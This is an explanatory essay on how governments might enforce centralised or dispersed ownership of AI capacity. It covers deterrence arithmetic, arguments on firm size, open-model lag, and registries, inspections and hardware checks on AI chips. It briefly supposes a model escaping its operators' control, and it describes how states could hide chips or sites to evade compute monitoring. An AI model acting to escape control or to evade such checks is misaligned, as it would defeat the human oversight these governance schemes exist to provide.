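# Enforcing centralised or decentralised structures on an automated economy: monitoring, penalties and profit incentives

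## The two kinds of rule and what enforcing them requires

In an automated economy, AI systems and machines do most of the work, including much of the management. No country has one yet. Governments that expect one may want to settle in advance who owns and runs it. To do that, they would need structural rules, which are laws about who may own, control or run productive capacity. Most technology law instead governs how a product behaves, for example through crash tests for cars or safety evaluations of AI models before release. A company can pass every such test and still break a structural rule by owning too much or operating without the required licence.

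A centralising rule confines a capability or an industry to one or a few authorised operators. For example, a treaty could give a single international project the only licence to train the most capable AI models, making it an offence for any other laboratory to train one. A decentralising rule keeps ownership and control dispersed among many independent operators. For example, a law could forbid any owner to hold more than a tenth of the world's compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Both examples are hypothetical, and a real law could combine the two kinds of rule, say by licensing one project to train the most dangerous models while capping the share of ordinary capacity that any one company may own.

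The main argument for centralising is safety. If a model could help someone build a weapon, or could escape its operators' control, each additional holder adds another place where that could happen, and inspectors can watch one site more easily than a thousand. Competition adds to the danger. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected that under strong enough competition the makers of intelligent software would adopt changes that raise output even when they also raise the risk of insanity or altered values, because anyone who held back would lose the market.

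The case for dispersal rests on fear of concentrated power. Rulers and employers have always depended on people who could refuse to work for them, and the owner of most of the machines in an automated economy would depend on far fewer. In an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that competition between AI developers "helps prevent a concentration of power", and that they would rather see many companies succeed than one company win a race. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view, and the essay does not ask for a cap on anyone's holdings.

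A decentralised arrangement still needs a strong central authority to count every owner's share, identify who owns the shell companies and break up any owner that exceeds the limit. Ownership can be dispersed while enforcement is concentrated, and at world scale this combination might be necessary.

### Who could enforce such a rule

A national state is the obvious candidate to enforce such rules, though its reach mostly ends at the border. It has courts, police and tax records, and it can shut down a data centre.

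A coalition of states can enforce rules more widely if its members control something that outsiders need, such as a market or a supply chain. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. This group could become the core of such a coalition, but its aim is to secure its members' own supply, and limiting who may own AI would be a much larger step.

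A treaty body with inspectors, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, works inside states that have agreed to let it in. This need for consent is its weak point, and the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons showed that states can withhold consent before an inspectorate even exists. The talks run under a United Nations convention that has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one member can block a proposal. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The members agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

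A world authority would not need consent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general case a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives it two defining powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not be a world government, and it could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, so even a decentralised economy could exist under one.

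So the enforcer that exists and has police cannot reach everyone, and the enforcer that could reach everyone does not exist.

### What happens to a country that goes alone

Shulman's paper gives a short argument for doubting that national enforcement is enough. It concerns whole brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains faithful enough to do a person's work. A firm could save an emulation when it was concentrating best, run a copy of that saved state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on any job that takes less than an hour or so. An emulation that cared about its own survival would object to this, but one that cared only about the shared aims of its group of copies would not. Shulman called such groups superorganisms, and they could outbid everyone else for hardware in an open market.

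A government that found all this repugnant might forbid it, but the ban would reduce output. In growth models that Shulman took from the economist Robin Hanson, an economy of copyable workers might double every few weeks. At that pace, a productivity advantage could quickly give one country economic and military superiority. Other countries would drop their bans to avoid being overtaken, or the permissive country would spread its practices as it grew, by force if it chose. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would come to predominate unless global governance could control the competition.

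The abstract of a talk Shulman gave at Oxford in the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applies the argument to any intelligent software that can substitute for human labour, not just brain emulations. The argument also applies to structural rules. A country with an ownership cap is at a disadvantage if one giant firm staffed by AI proves the most productive way to organise work, as is a country with a licensed monopoly if many rival firms innovate faster.

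The handicap matters more when growth is faster. If two economies start at equal size and the freer one doubles every 4 weeks while the restricted one doubles every 5, the ratio between them after *t* weeks is 2^(*t*/4 − *t*/5), or about 6 after a year. With the same proportional handicap at more familiar growth rates, 3 per cent a year against 2.4, the gap after a year is about 0.6 per cent, and a sixfold lead takes roughly three centuries. Even at 10 per cent against 8, it takes about one century. Shulman's argument is therefore strong if automation makes growth explosive, but much weaker if automation only makes growth fast. Doubling in weeks is a projection from models, and nobody has observed anything close to it.

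It also assumes that countries compete in a way that punishes the less productive. Wei Dai and the AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed mainly about this in the comments on Dai (2019), *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Dai held that countries limit the size of companies partly because bloated monopolies make an economy less efficient. If copies of a single AI could run merged companies without the usual internal conflicts, he argued, competition would instead push countries to allow larger companies. Shah thought the limits came more from domestic fear of concentrated power. He questioned what countries were competing on, since a sluggish economy doesn't eliminate a country the way bankruptcy eliminates a firm. He did accept that direct military competition would create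 the pressure Dai described.

Dai answered that countries that hold out would lose resources and bargaining power even if they survived, and that leaders and voters care about their country's standing in the world. He pointed to the many people in the West who favoured central planning while the Soviet economy looked as if it might pull ahead. He admitted that this episode is also a warning against predicting the future from theory.

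Shah seems right about a peaceful world with moderate growth, where a country can keep an inefficient rule for generations. His objection offers little reassurance to a country with a hostile neighbour whose economy doubles every month. A national rule can also survive without achieving much. An ownership cap gives citizens much of what they wanted even if no other country adopts one, because it prevents a single owner from controlling their economy. But a national monopoly on dangerous models gives them far less if a foreign laboratory can train and release the same model.

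AI companies already describe a small version of the same problem. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost"; it wants shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and would not use a frontier model to improve its successors for 14 days after training it. Both companies acted voluntarily, and a delay of weeks is perhaps about as much restraint as a company will accept while its competitors are free to continue.

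An agreement between states would remove the handicap if everyone kept it. Shulman expected a treaty between distrustful powers to fail without inspection and enforcement, and he proposed using emulations as the inspectors. Each party would contribute copies to joint teams, and any member could raise the alarm independently. The teams would regularly be reset to a saved state so that no inspector could take a host country's secrets home. It is unclear whether states would trust software that far.

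### The deterrence condition

Whichever institution enforces a rule has to make breaking it less attractive than complying. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, in which a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other use. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as much as burglary, so it extends easily to companies.

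Let G be the gain from violation, meaning the extra profit or power an actor expects from breaking the rule, compared with obeying it. Let p be the probability that the authorities find, prove and punish the violation, and F the sanction, the loss they then impose. A violator who escapes keeps G. A violator who does not is left with G − F. The average result is

p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF

and the violation is unprofitable when

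**pF > G**

Becker's own formula wraps each outcome in a utility function to allow for attitudes to risk. The simple version holds for a risk-neutral actor, who cares only about the average. Someone who dislikes risk will stop at a lower sanction, and a gambler needs a higher one. In numbers:

- Gain from violation: G = 100
- Chance of detection and punishment: p = 1/5
- Sanction required: F > 100 ÷ 1/5 = 500

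The sanction F has to exceed five times the gain because four violators in five pay nothing. At F = 400 a violator still gains 20 on average, and at F = 600 loses 20. F includes everything the violator forfeits, so if a court confiscates the gain of 100, an additional fine of just over 400 is enough. If the chance of detection drops to one in twenty, F has to exceed 2,000.

In theory, detection and severity are interchangeable because only their product matters. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally disagreed, believing that changing the probability of conviction had more effect than changing the punishment. He added that none of the prominent theories explained why. For structural rules, one reason to rely on detection is that the penalty, F, is limited, since a company cannot lose more than it has and a state cannot be imprisoned.

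The gain G may also grow. Suppose the forbidden activity grows as fast as Shulman's emulation economy, so that the gain of 100 doubles every month. After four months the gain is 1,600, and the sanction needed to deter it has risen from just over 500 to just over 8,000. If a legislature wrote a fixed fine into law, violators could treat it as a modest licence fee within the year.

Enforcement costs money too. Becker wanted to minimise the total loss from offences, policing and punishment. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury, 2019) explains that this implies an optimal amount of crime that is generally above zero. This reasoning suits an ownership cap reasonably well, because the economy remains dispersed even if a few firms creep to 12 per cent when the limit is 10. It is a poor fit for a monopoly on dangerous models, since one undetected laboratory may be enough to defeat the purpose.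 The centralised rule therefore requires a much higher probability of detection (p) than the cap, or else a sanction so large that hardly anyone tries to break the rule.

The three quantities still have to be found for real cases. For the licensed project, G is the money or power a rival could gain with an unlicensed model, and p depends on whether outsiders can notice a large training run. For the cap, G is the profit from growing past the limit, and p depends on tracing who really controls a company or a fleet of AI systems. In both cases, F depends on what the violator has to lose and whether the enforcer can take it.

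Enforcement also requires an authority that remains willing to punish, which Becker's model assumes. In Shulman's scenario, the government gains from not enforcing the rule, because its economy then grows faster. The deterrence condition therefore applies to the government as well, and only other governments can enforce it.

### The position in December 2026

No global structural rule on AI exists. President Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and will not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Washington and Beijing have a new dialogue that covers testing practices and warnings of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The US Treasury Secretary said Trump and Xi also agreed that humans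 must take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that includes this agreement. Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to win a "Manchester" pact on human intervention, incident reporting and independent testing. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that this is still only a British proposal. Its terms concern how developers behave and leave open who may own or run AI.

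## Whether profit favours large or small firms when AI does the work

An ownership cap is easy to enforce where companies would stay small anyway, because nobody gains much by breaking it, but in an industry that tends towards one giant firm, breaking the cap would bring a large profit every year. The gain from violation, G, depends on how far the legally required structure is from the most profitable one. Nobody knows which structure would be most profitable in an automated economy, but economists have a fairly good account of what keeps firms small now, and much of it concerns the limits of human workers and managers.

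### Why firms stop growing

Prices direct resources in a market, but *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) pointed out that inside a firm a manager decides who does what. Firms exist because using the market costs money. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree terms and check the goods, and a firm that does the work itself saves these transaction costs.

*The Nature of the Firm* argues that production is split among many firms mainly because directing resources gets harder as their number grows. A firm stops growing when directing one more worker or machine would cost as much as buying the same output from outside.

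Some of the difficulty comes from people's differing aims, which economists call a principal-agent problem. A department head may exaggerate the budget she needs or hide a mistake, so the owners pay for audits, bonuses and supervisors. Other costs would remain even if every employee were loyal, because staff would still have to share what they know and follow a plan too large for any one of them to grasp.

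AI could lower both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of buying it from others, the two costs Coase compared. If loyal AI workers make a large firm easier to run, firms will grow. But if AI agents can find a supplier, settle a contract and check the delivery for a few pence, a small firm can buy in what a large one does for itself, and firms may shrink.

### Dai's argument for very large firms

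Dai expected the costs inside the firm to fall sharply. In his account, a large firm already has the advantage of spreading its fixed costs over more customers, and its product may become more useful as more people use it. Monopolies in different industries can also merge and stop overcharging one another. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies stop growing at a certain size.

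Dai then imagined replacing the staff with copies of an AGI that all try to do what the chief executive wants. Costs that come from differences in values, such as office politics, monitoring and the effort people spend on looking valuable, would almost disappear, and so would losses from private information. A monopolist can't find out what customers would pay by asking them, because they would name a low figure, but copies with the same goals could ask one another and get an honest answer. Nothing in this account stops a firm from growing until one AGI runs the whole economy, and Dai thought some countries might foresee this and nationalise everything under a single AGI to outgrow the rest.

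Bostrom made much the same point earlier in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on Dai's post. He added that an AI project with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe into informing. Regulators rely on informers too, so the loyalty that makes a huge firm more profitable also makes its violations harder to detect. It therefore raises G and lowers p.

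The argument assumes that developers can reliably make AI systems share one set of goals. It also leaves open how many giant firms there would be. If several companies have similarly capable AI, all can shed their coordination costs, and each may grow without absorbing the others. A firm made of copies of one system might also make the same mistake everywhere at once, which would give its rivals an opportunity.

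### What a merger ban costs

An example shows how monopolies that overcharge one another lose money. Suppose only one company makes a component, at a cost of 20 per unit, and only one other company turns it into a finished product, at no further cost. At a price of P, customers buy 100 − P units.

If the component maker charges *w*, the seller of the finished product earns (P − *w*)(100 − P). The seller maximises this by setting P = (100 + *w*)/2, and so buys (100 − *w*)/2 components. The component maker, anticipating this, maximises its own profit, (*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2, by charging *w* = 60. The customer then pays 80, because each company has added its own markup. A merged company would count the component at its production cost of 20 and charge the customer 60.

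| | Two separate monopolies | One merged company |
|---|---|---|
| Price to customers | 80 | 60 |
| Units sold | 20 | 40 |
| Combined profit | 800 + 400 = 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Customers' surplus | 200 | 800 |

Under a ban on this merger, profit would be 400 lower and customers' surplus (the value they get above what they pay) 600 lower than if it were allowed, so owners and customers would both press the government to lift the ban. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, list the removal of such markups as a benefit of vertical integration (a merger between a supplier and its customer), but they also warn that the merged firm may cut its rivals off from supplies they need.

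If a regulator detects one violation in five, it needs a penalty of more than 2,000 to deter a gain of 400. That exceeds the merged company's entire profit of 1,600. A formal merger is hard to hide, so the regulator could block it. But the two companies could earn the same 400 by contract. The component maker would sell at 20, the finished product would sell at 60, and the two would share the profit through a fixed fee. A register of owners would still show two independent firms.

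A merger between competitors, by contrast, harms customers. If two companies make the same finished product at a cost of 20 and undercut each other until the price is also 20, they earn nothing. Merging would earn them 1,600, four times the gain in the supplier's case, but their customers would lose 2,400 of surplus and have good reason to complain to the regulator. An ownership cap would forbid both mergers if the companies were large enough. The public would probably support its enforcers for blocking the competitors' merger and be irritated when they blocked the supplier's.

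### Shah's objections

In the comments on Dai's post, Shah found the argument compelling for human-level AI that reliably serves one person, then looked for costs that shared goals would not remove. In his experience of large companies, he had shared his employer's goals but found the company's plan too large and complicated to understand. Loyal AIs might face the same problem, since explaining the whole plan to every worker could be very expensive.

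Dai answered, drawing on an idea of Hanson's, that a firm of loyal workers could let each division run like a separate company. The chief executive would step in only where coordination brought a clear gain, for example by making divisions charge one another at cost, so a merger would bring some savings with no downside. Shah replied that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the owner would lose the information that comes from seeing which companies fail. Dai thought separate accounts for each division would provide most of that information. Shah worried that if a division became the only producer in its field, the owner would have nothing to compare it with, though he wasn't sure this would happen and guessed that the effect was small.

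Shah eventually came to think that differences in aims cost firms considerably more than the other problems he had raised. Dai was less certain than his post suggested. He noted Hanson's claim that even workers with identical values might coordinate badly, and said he had never found Hanson's list of the reasons.

Shah also pointed to a different kind of AI economy, described by the researcher Eric Drexler, in which many specialised services each perform one task. Services built for different purposes would have principal-agent problems with one another, so the savings Dai described would not appear. Dai agreed, and saw this as a reason to expect competition to replace such services with a single general system.

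Their disagreement about antitrust law bears more directly on structural rules. Shah expected today's institutions to keep stopping companies from gaining too much power. Dai understood merger law to forbid only deals that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. On that reading, a merger between two companies with monopolies in different industries might be legal, because they don't compete. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would apply, and both admitted they knew little about the subject. If Dai is right, existing law would permit many of the mergers that AI makes profitable, and a cap on total size would require new legislation.

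In his last objection, Shah doubted that countries compete as firms do. Without competitive pressure, he argued, governments would centralise only if they thought through the long-term effects of AI, considered this particular argument and trusted it enough to act. Dai replied that many countries would centralise without such reasoning, because some authoritarian governments already lean towards central control and other countries lack laws strong enough to stop their markets from concentrating.

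Dai's argument about firms is the stronger one, provided that AI systems can be made loyal. If an owner can make 400 by merging two monopolies, the profit alone is reason enough to do it.

### When headquarters knows as much as the branch

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reached a similar conclusion to Dai's, but their argument rests on knowledge rather than shared goals. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning must fail because the knowledge it requires is scattered among people on the spot, and much of it is never written down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig modelled what happens if AI can record and use that knowledge.

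Picture a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager can put effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If she owns her café, she can threaten to run it alone, which gets her a larger share of the proceeds and so encourages her to make the effort. If headquarters owns it, she loses that fallback, but headquarters can coordinate the two cafés. Two numbers describe the trade-off:

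- λ (lambda) is how many times more productive her effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. With no gain from coordination, λ = 1.
- α (alpha) is the fraction of that effort's value, measured without the coordination gain, that she could realise on her own. It runs from 0 to 1.

The parties split the proceeds according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they might join the business. With two managers, this rule gives a weight of 1/6 to what a manager produces in partnership with headquarters and 1/2 to what she could produce alone. Central ownership is then more efficient whenever

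λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or **λ > 1 + 3α**

When a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), central ownership is favoured if coordination raises the productivity of her effort by more than 60 per cent. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be favoured with smaller increases.

The model represents Hayek's objection as knowledge that the manager can't pass on to headquarters. The café would then be useless without her, so central ownership would weaken her incentive and gain nothing, and local ownership is always better. If AI turns her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, the condition above applies again.

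Headquarters must also be able to process all that data. With *N* branches and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 branches and α = 0.2, if headquarters can handle 10 branches, one owner is more efficient than a hundred only when λ is above 12, which most businesses have no hope of reaching. If AI lets headquarters handle 50 branches, the threshold falls to 2.4, and if it can handle all 100, the threshold falls to 1.2. A coordination gain of a quarter would then be enough.

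A regulator can use the model to predict the direction of change in firm size, but not how large firms will become, because λ and α could take almost any value in a given industry. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons for keeping decisions local. AI handles rare situations poorly when it has little data on them, signals take time to travel, and people may want a human judge or coach whatever the cost. They note that the argument for centralising reverses if branches become able to copy headquarters' own expertise. For example, an independent café with an AI system as good as the chain's head office has less reason to join the chain.

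Their evidence comes from earlier computing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central expert system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector, the four-firm share has risen by only 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. This fits the theory, but shops had other reasons to consolidate, and the authors accept that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

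### Scale and competition among AI developers

AI developers have their own economies of scale. They pay a huge fixed cost to train a model and comparatively little to run it for each additional customer. They can also adapt the same model to copyediting, programming or medical advice, so one training run serves many industries. Korinek and Vipra reported that the compute used for leading models had grown about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold.

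Rising fixed costs reduce the number of developers a market can support. Suppose customers pay developers 100 a year beyond the cost of running the models, and training a competitive model costs 20. Five developers can recover their costs. If training costs triple every year while the market only doubles, then after two years the market yields 400, a model costs 180, and only two developers can survive. If the market also triples, five can still survive. Korinek and Vipra described the effect of rising fixed costs as a growing pull towards natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve most cheaply. They thought it unclear whether costs or markets would grow faster.

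Yet they found fierce competition among the leaders. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This evidence is two years old, and it suggests that firms with high fixed costs can compete intensely for as long as investors cover their losses. Digital platforms went through a similar period of losses before most competitors disappeared and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

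Network effects entrench AI developers less than they entrenched the platforms, because a person who uses a chatbot gains little when other people join. But unlike a platform, a laboratory with better AI can use it to build its next model faster. If research doesn't become difficult too quickly, a dispersal rule might therefore have to restrain a company whose lead keeps growing.

### How quickly others catch up

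A leader's earnings also depend on how long others take to match it. Many developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The research organisation Epoch AI compared the best of these with the best closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Between January and May 2026, the open models trailed by four months on average. By this measure, an open model has caught up once it is not significantly worse than an earlier leader. The lag is six months if the open model has to score strictly higher.

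The true gap is probably wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones, and the leading companies don't release everything they have. *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, as of October 2026. Even a month in which a licensed project has no equal is useful to a safety regulator, but half a year is short for a law to exploit, because most legislatures need longer than that to pass a bill.

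The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. Less than 20 months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent while improving its quality, according to Korinek and Vipra. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a model, R1, that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, Epoch AI reported. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less than the best ones.

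Early open models were more impressive than useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas two more recent Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM 5.3 also turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A rule that confines dangerous capabilities to one operator would have to deal with capabilities like this in models that anyone can already download.

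Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considered whether AI companies can keep up with leaders that spend ten times as much. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Such followers can reconstruct published or rumoured methods, as a small academic team did when it came close to reproducing the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months. They can also train on a stronger model's answers, often called distillation. Epoch tentatively estimated that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several times over but probably not tenfold, so copying narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

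Whether profit favours large or small firms also depends partly on whether companies keep giving models away. Korinek and Vipra explained that Meta released its Llama models free partly because it earned its money from advertising and had little to lose. According to Epoch AI, Meta was moving towards closed models by April 2026, and Alibaba showed signs of doing the same. Open models could become scarce even if no law restricts them.

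### Which rule profit works against

A dispersal rule is expensive to obey where larger firms are more profitable, as in training the most advanced models, in chains of monopolies that could merge, and in any business where a central AI can coordinate hundreds of branches. The incentive to break the cap grows as AI improves, because a headquarters that can handle more branches gains more from owning them. The cap costs firms almost nothing where a small firm can rent or download nearly the same AI as a large one and coordination adds little.

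A concentration rule is expensive to maintain where copying is cheap. In the market from the merger example, a sole licensed seller charges 60 and earns 1,600. An unlicensed rival with the same running cost could charge 59, take every customer and earn 1,599, almost the entire monopoly profit, less whatever it spent on copying the product. If more violators follow, the price drops towards 20, which eliminates both the illegal profit and the monopoly. Customers are then 2,400 better off, so they are unlikely to report anyone. A company can also break the rule without needing sales revenue, for example by releasing a model free to damage a competitor.

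The licensed operator can make copying harder by keeping its best model to itself, since rivals then can't train on the model's answers. This would suit a project whose purpose is safety, but it would also leave customers without the model and make them willing to pay an unlicensed supplier more.

Profit can favour large firms at one time and small firms at another in the same industry. When a new model first appears, training costs keep most competitors out, so a licensed monopoly is fairly easy to defend, while a law that splits the work among many developers gives up the savings of scale. About six months later, based on lags measured in 2026, cheaper copies are available and profit favours dispersal. Regulators would then have to enforce the licence against everyone who could run a copy. If AI-assisted research extended the leader's advantage from months to years, the licence would become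 easier to enforce and the ownership cap much harder.

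## Monitoring chips and data centres

To enforce a licence or an ownership cap, a regulator needs something it can count. The chips used to train AI models are easier to track than the models themselves, which are files that their holders can copy to a drive and carry away. The chips are expensive and specialised, and the developer of a leading model needs thousands of them at once, in buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reported in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. They thought governments could probably prevent secret chip production for years by tracking those factories and their lithography machines.

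Regulators usually measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs on the numbers inside a model. Nvidia's H100 chip, often used for comparison, performs at most 989 trillion of them a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 12,000 H100s for 100 days. In practice it would need more chips or more time, because no cluster runs at full speed.

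To enforce a ban on large training runs, a regulator has to know how many operations each cluster performed. To confine training to licensed sites, it has to know where the chips are, and to enforce an ownership cap, it has to know each owner's share of the world total. The cap tolerates much larger errors than the ban. Suppose the world has chips equal to 20 million H100s and nobody may own more than a tenth. A company with 1.8 million registered would have to hide another 200,000 to reach the limit, but a laboratory that hid 12,000 could complete a banned run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months.

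Scher and Thiergart designed their survey around the hardest opponent, a state that may spend billions of dollars on cheating. They wanted monitoring that would make violations far harder for such a state, for example by stretching a forbidden run to more than a hundred times its normal length. A run of 100 days would take over 27 years. Most companies would give up much sooner, so a measure too weak to stop a state could still support a national ownership cap.

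### From the factory to the data centre

Monitoring would begin at the factory. The manufacturer would give each chip an identifier and record its first buyer in a registry, which anyone who later sold the chip would have to update. If ownership were capped, each owner's share of the chips would also be calculated from the registry.

Chips already in use are harder to register. Millions of them left the factory before any registry existed, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no authority that had tracked them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argued that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number. Someone with 12,000 unregistered chips can train the same model whether the world has two million others or two hundred million. For an ownership cap, however, it is reasonable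 to hope that the problem will fade as old chips become a smaller share of the total every year.

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each measure would take to prepare, along with what outsiders would learn from it.

| Measure | What it shows | Time to prepare | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Who should have which chips, and where | Under 1 year | The size and location of each owner's stock |
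| Counting chips on site | Whether the registered chips are there | Under 1 year | The layout and equipment of the building |
| Guarded gates and cameras | Whether chips enter or leave unrecorded | Under 2 years | The pace of expansion and repair |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years | A general location |
| Tamper-evident seals | Whether someone has opened the hardware | 1–5 years | Very little |
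| Satellite images | New buildings and power plants | Under 1 year | Whatever is visible from above |

Location signals rely on the speed of light. A server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and timings from several servers can narrow down its position. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the check works only if that key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state.

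Counting is the cruder method, but governments could start it immediately. Operators declare their data centres, and inspectors visit and check a random sample of chip identifiers. If an operator has removed 5 per cent of its chips, a sample of 100 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent are missing, the chance is 63 per cent. Between visits, cameras and guarded gates are needed to detect any movement of chips. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar monitoring under the START treaty on nuclear missiles.

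The number of sites matters a great deal to inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to AMC Insights (2026), a blog of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. There are tens of thousands of data centres, though probably only a small fraction hold AI chips.

Scher and Thiergart suggested moving AI chips into fewer buildings. People and companies could still own the chips inside, or rent them as cloud customers do now. A law could thus keep ownership dispersed while concentrating the sites, which would make an ownership cap easier to enforce. But whoever guards the buildings could switch off every owner's machines, and a government that wanted to seize the economy would have only a few sites to take over.

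### Data centres that nobody declares

A register contains only what owners have reported or inspectors have found, so states would also search for secret sites. They could examine satellite images, look for unexplained demand on the power grid, intercept communications and recruit informants. Large construction projects are easy to spot in satellite images, but it is hard to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and sometimes from other industrial buildings.

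Scher and Thiergart thought searches might work for sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips, but they expected smaller sites to be too easy to hide. This is a serious limitation because 12,000 H100s are enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several distant sites, which allows each site to be even smaller. For these reasons, they recommended tracking chips from the factory onwards, with searches for buildings as a supplement. How well tracking works depends on how many chips escape the register, including through smuggling.

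### What the chips are doing

A registered chip in a declared building could still be training a forbidden model. Switching the chip off is the simplest way to rule this out, but an automated economy would depend on these chips, so a regulator needs to tell permitted work from forbidden work while they are running.

The usual method is to compare the chip-hours a site had available with those the operator can account for. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator can prove what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, 200,000 remain unexplained. At full speed, that is enough for about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The inspector can therefore rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP at the site that month, but not one of 10^23.

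To check the operator's records, inspectors could repeat a random part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. They would need the operator's code, and often the model itself. Scher and Thiergart compared the sensitivity of this information, in some futures where a treaty might be necessary, to that of the location of nuclear weapons. Building a data centre that two rival powers both trust would also be hard.

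A regulator could restrict training without having inspectors read code by limiting the connections between chips. Training on many chips requires them to exchange large updates constantly, whereas answering a customer's question in text requires little traffic between groups of chips. The regulator could therefore let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but allow only a narrow link out of each group. Scher and Thiergart considered this one of the best options if governments needed verification soon, because it requires only small changes to existing equipment. The limit would hamper some legitimate work, such as generating video, and a new training method that exchanges less data could defeat it.

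Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, set out six layers of checking. Half of them rely on hardware:

- **Features inside the chip** can make it keep a signed record of the software it runs. They give the clearest view, but a state would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed or manufactured.
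- **Network taps** copy the data that passes between chips, so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, though the strongest versions require new equipment around the chip.
- **Sensors** measure quantities such as electricity use. The readings show whether the declared work adds up to all the work the site performed.

None of these hardware layers is ready to withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expected that states could evade the hardware until researchers made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart described a simpler device that might be ready sooner, a small secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a sealed box and destroys the chip if anyone opens the box. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than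 two years.

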